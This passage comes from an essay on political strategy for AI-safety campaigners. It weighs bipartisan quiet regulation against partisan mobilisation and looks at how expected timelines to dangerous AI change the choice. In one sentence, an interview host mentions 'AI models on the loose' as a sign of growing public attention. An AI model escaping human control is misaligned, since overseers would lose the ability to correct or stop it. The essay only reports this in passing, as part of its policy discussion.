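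Campaigners for a treaty should want AI to be a prominent concern shared by both parties, since a treaty needs Republican votes and a reason for senators to accept its drawbacks. Public support without pressure has not been enough. In October 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Yet *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that federal policy that year removed obstacles for the industry.

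Keeping AI risk obscure and bipartisan suits people who want audits or incident reports. State legislators had some success under these conditions. *How new issues become polarized* includes case studies of AI laws passed in Idaho, a Republican state, and in Colorado and Illinois, which Democrats control. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to pass quietly, because AI companies would notice it even if the public did not.

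Critics of protest fear that AI risk will become a prominent issue divided by party, but that outcome gives one party a reason to act. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier want this to happen. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), they complain that few leaders are taking a strong stand on AI and urge them to do so. States could act first, as California and New York already have with laws on the most advanced models, but state laws can also get in the way of a national one. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht suggests that Democrats may not want to hurry a federal bill because they doubt it would add anything to the California and New York laws.

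The worst case for campaigners is an issue that divides the parties but gets little public attention. They would then lack the other party's votes, and too few people would care about the issue to make their own party spend time on it.

AI is becoming a less obscure issue whatever campaigners do. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview with Leicht, the host said the issue felt much more prominent than it had six months earlier, and mentioned data-centre protests and AI models on the loose. Few voters rank AI as their top issue yet, so campaigners may still be able to pursue technical rules quietly, but probably not for long.

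### How the time available changes the choice

People who expect dangerous systems before 2029 cannot rely on Democrats alone, because Trump can veto Democratic bills until January of that year. They need Republican votes or the president's agreement, so losing Republican support would hurt them most. They also have less reason to worry about a party gap that takes decades to grow, as the one on climate change did. For them, a march could be worth its risks if it makes Republican senators nervous about voters at home, but not if it looks like a Democratic rally.

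One party's support is more valuable if campaigners have ten or twenty years. Climate campaigners failed to get a major bill through Congress in 2010 but succeeded in 2022, when Democrats next controlled both Congress and the presidency. British opponents of slavery, whom the head of PauseAI UK cites as a model, founded their committee in 1787 and saw Parliament ban the slave trade in 1807. Full abolition took about three more decades. Campaigners with that much time can recover from a defeat, but the other party also has time to repeal what they win.

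Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues for mobilising early, because it may be too late to act once everyone can see the danger. Leicht also wants to act early, but by drafting policies that politicians can adopt when public concern arrives. The two kinds of preparation can be done together. If an accident suddenly frightened both parties, Congress would need a workable bill within weeks, and nobody could write a treaty or build a national organisation that quickly.
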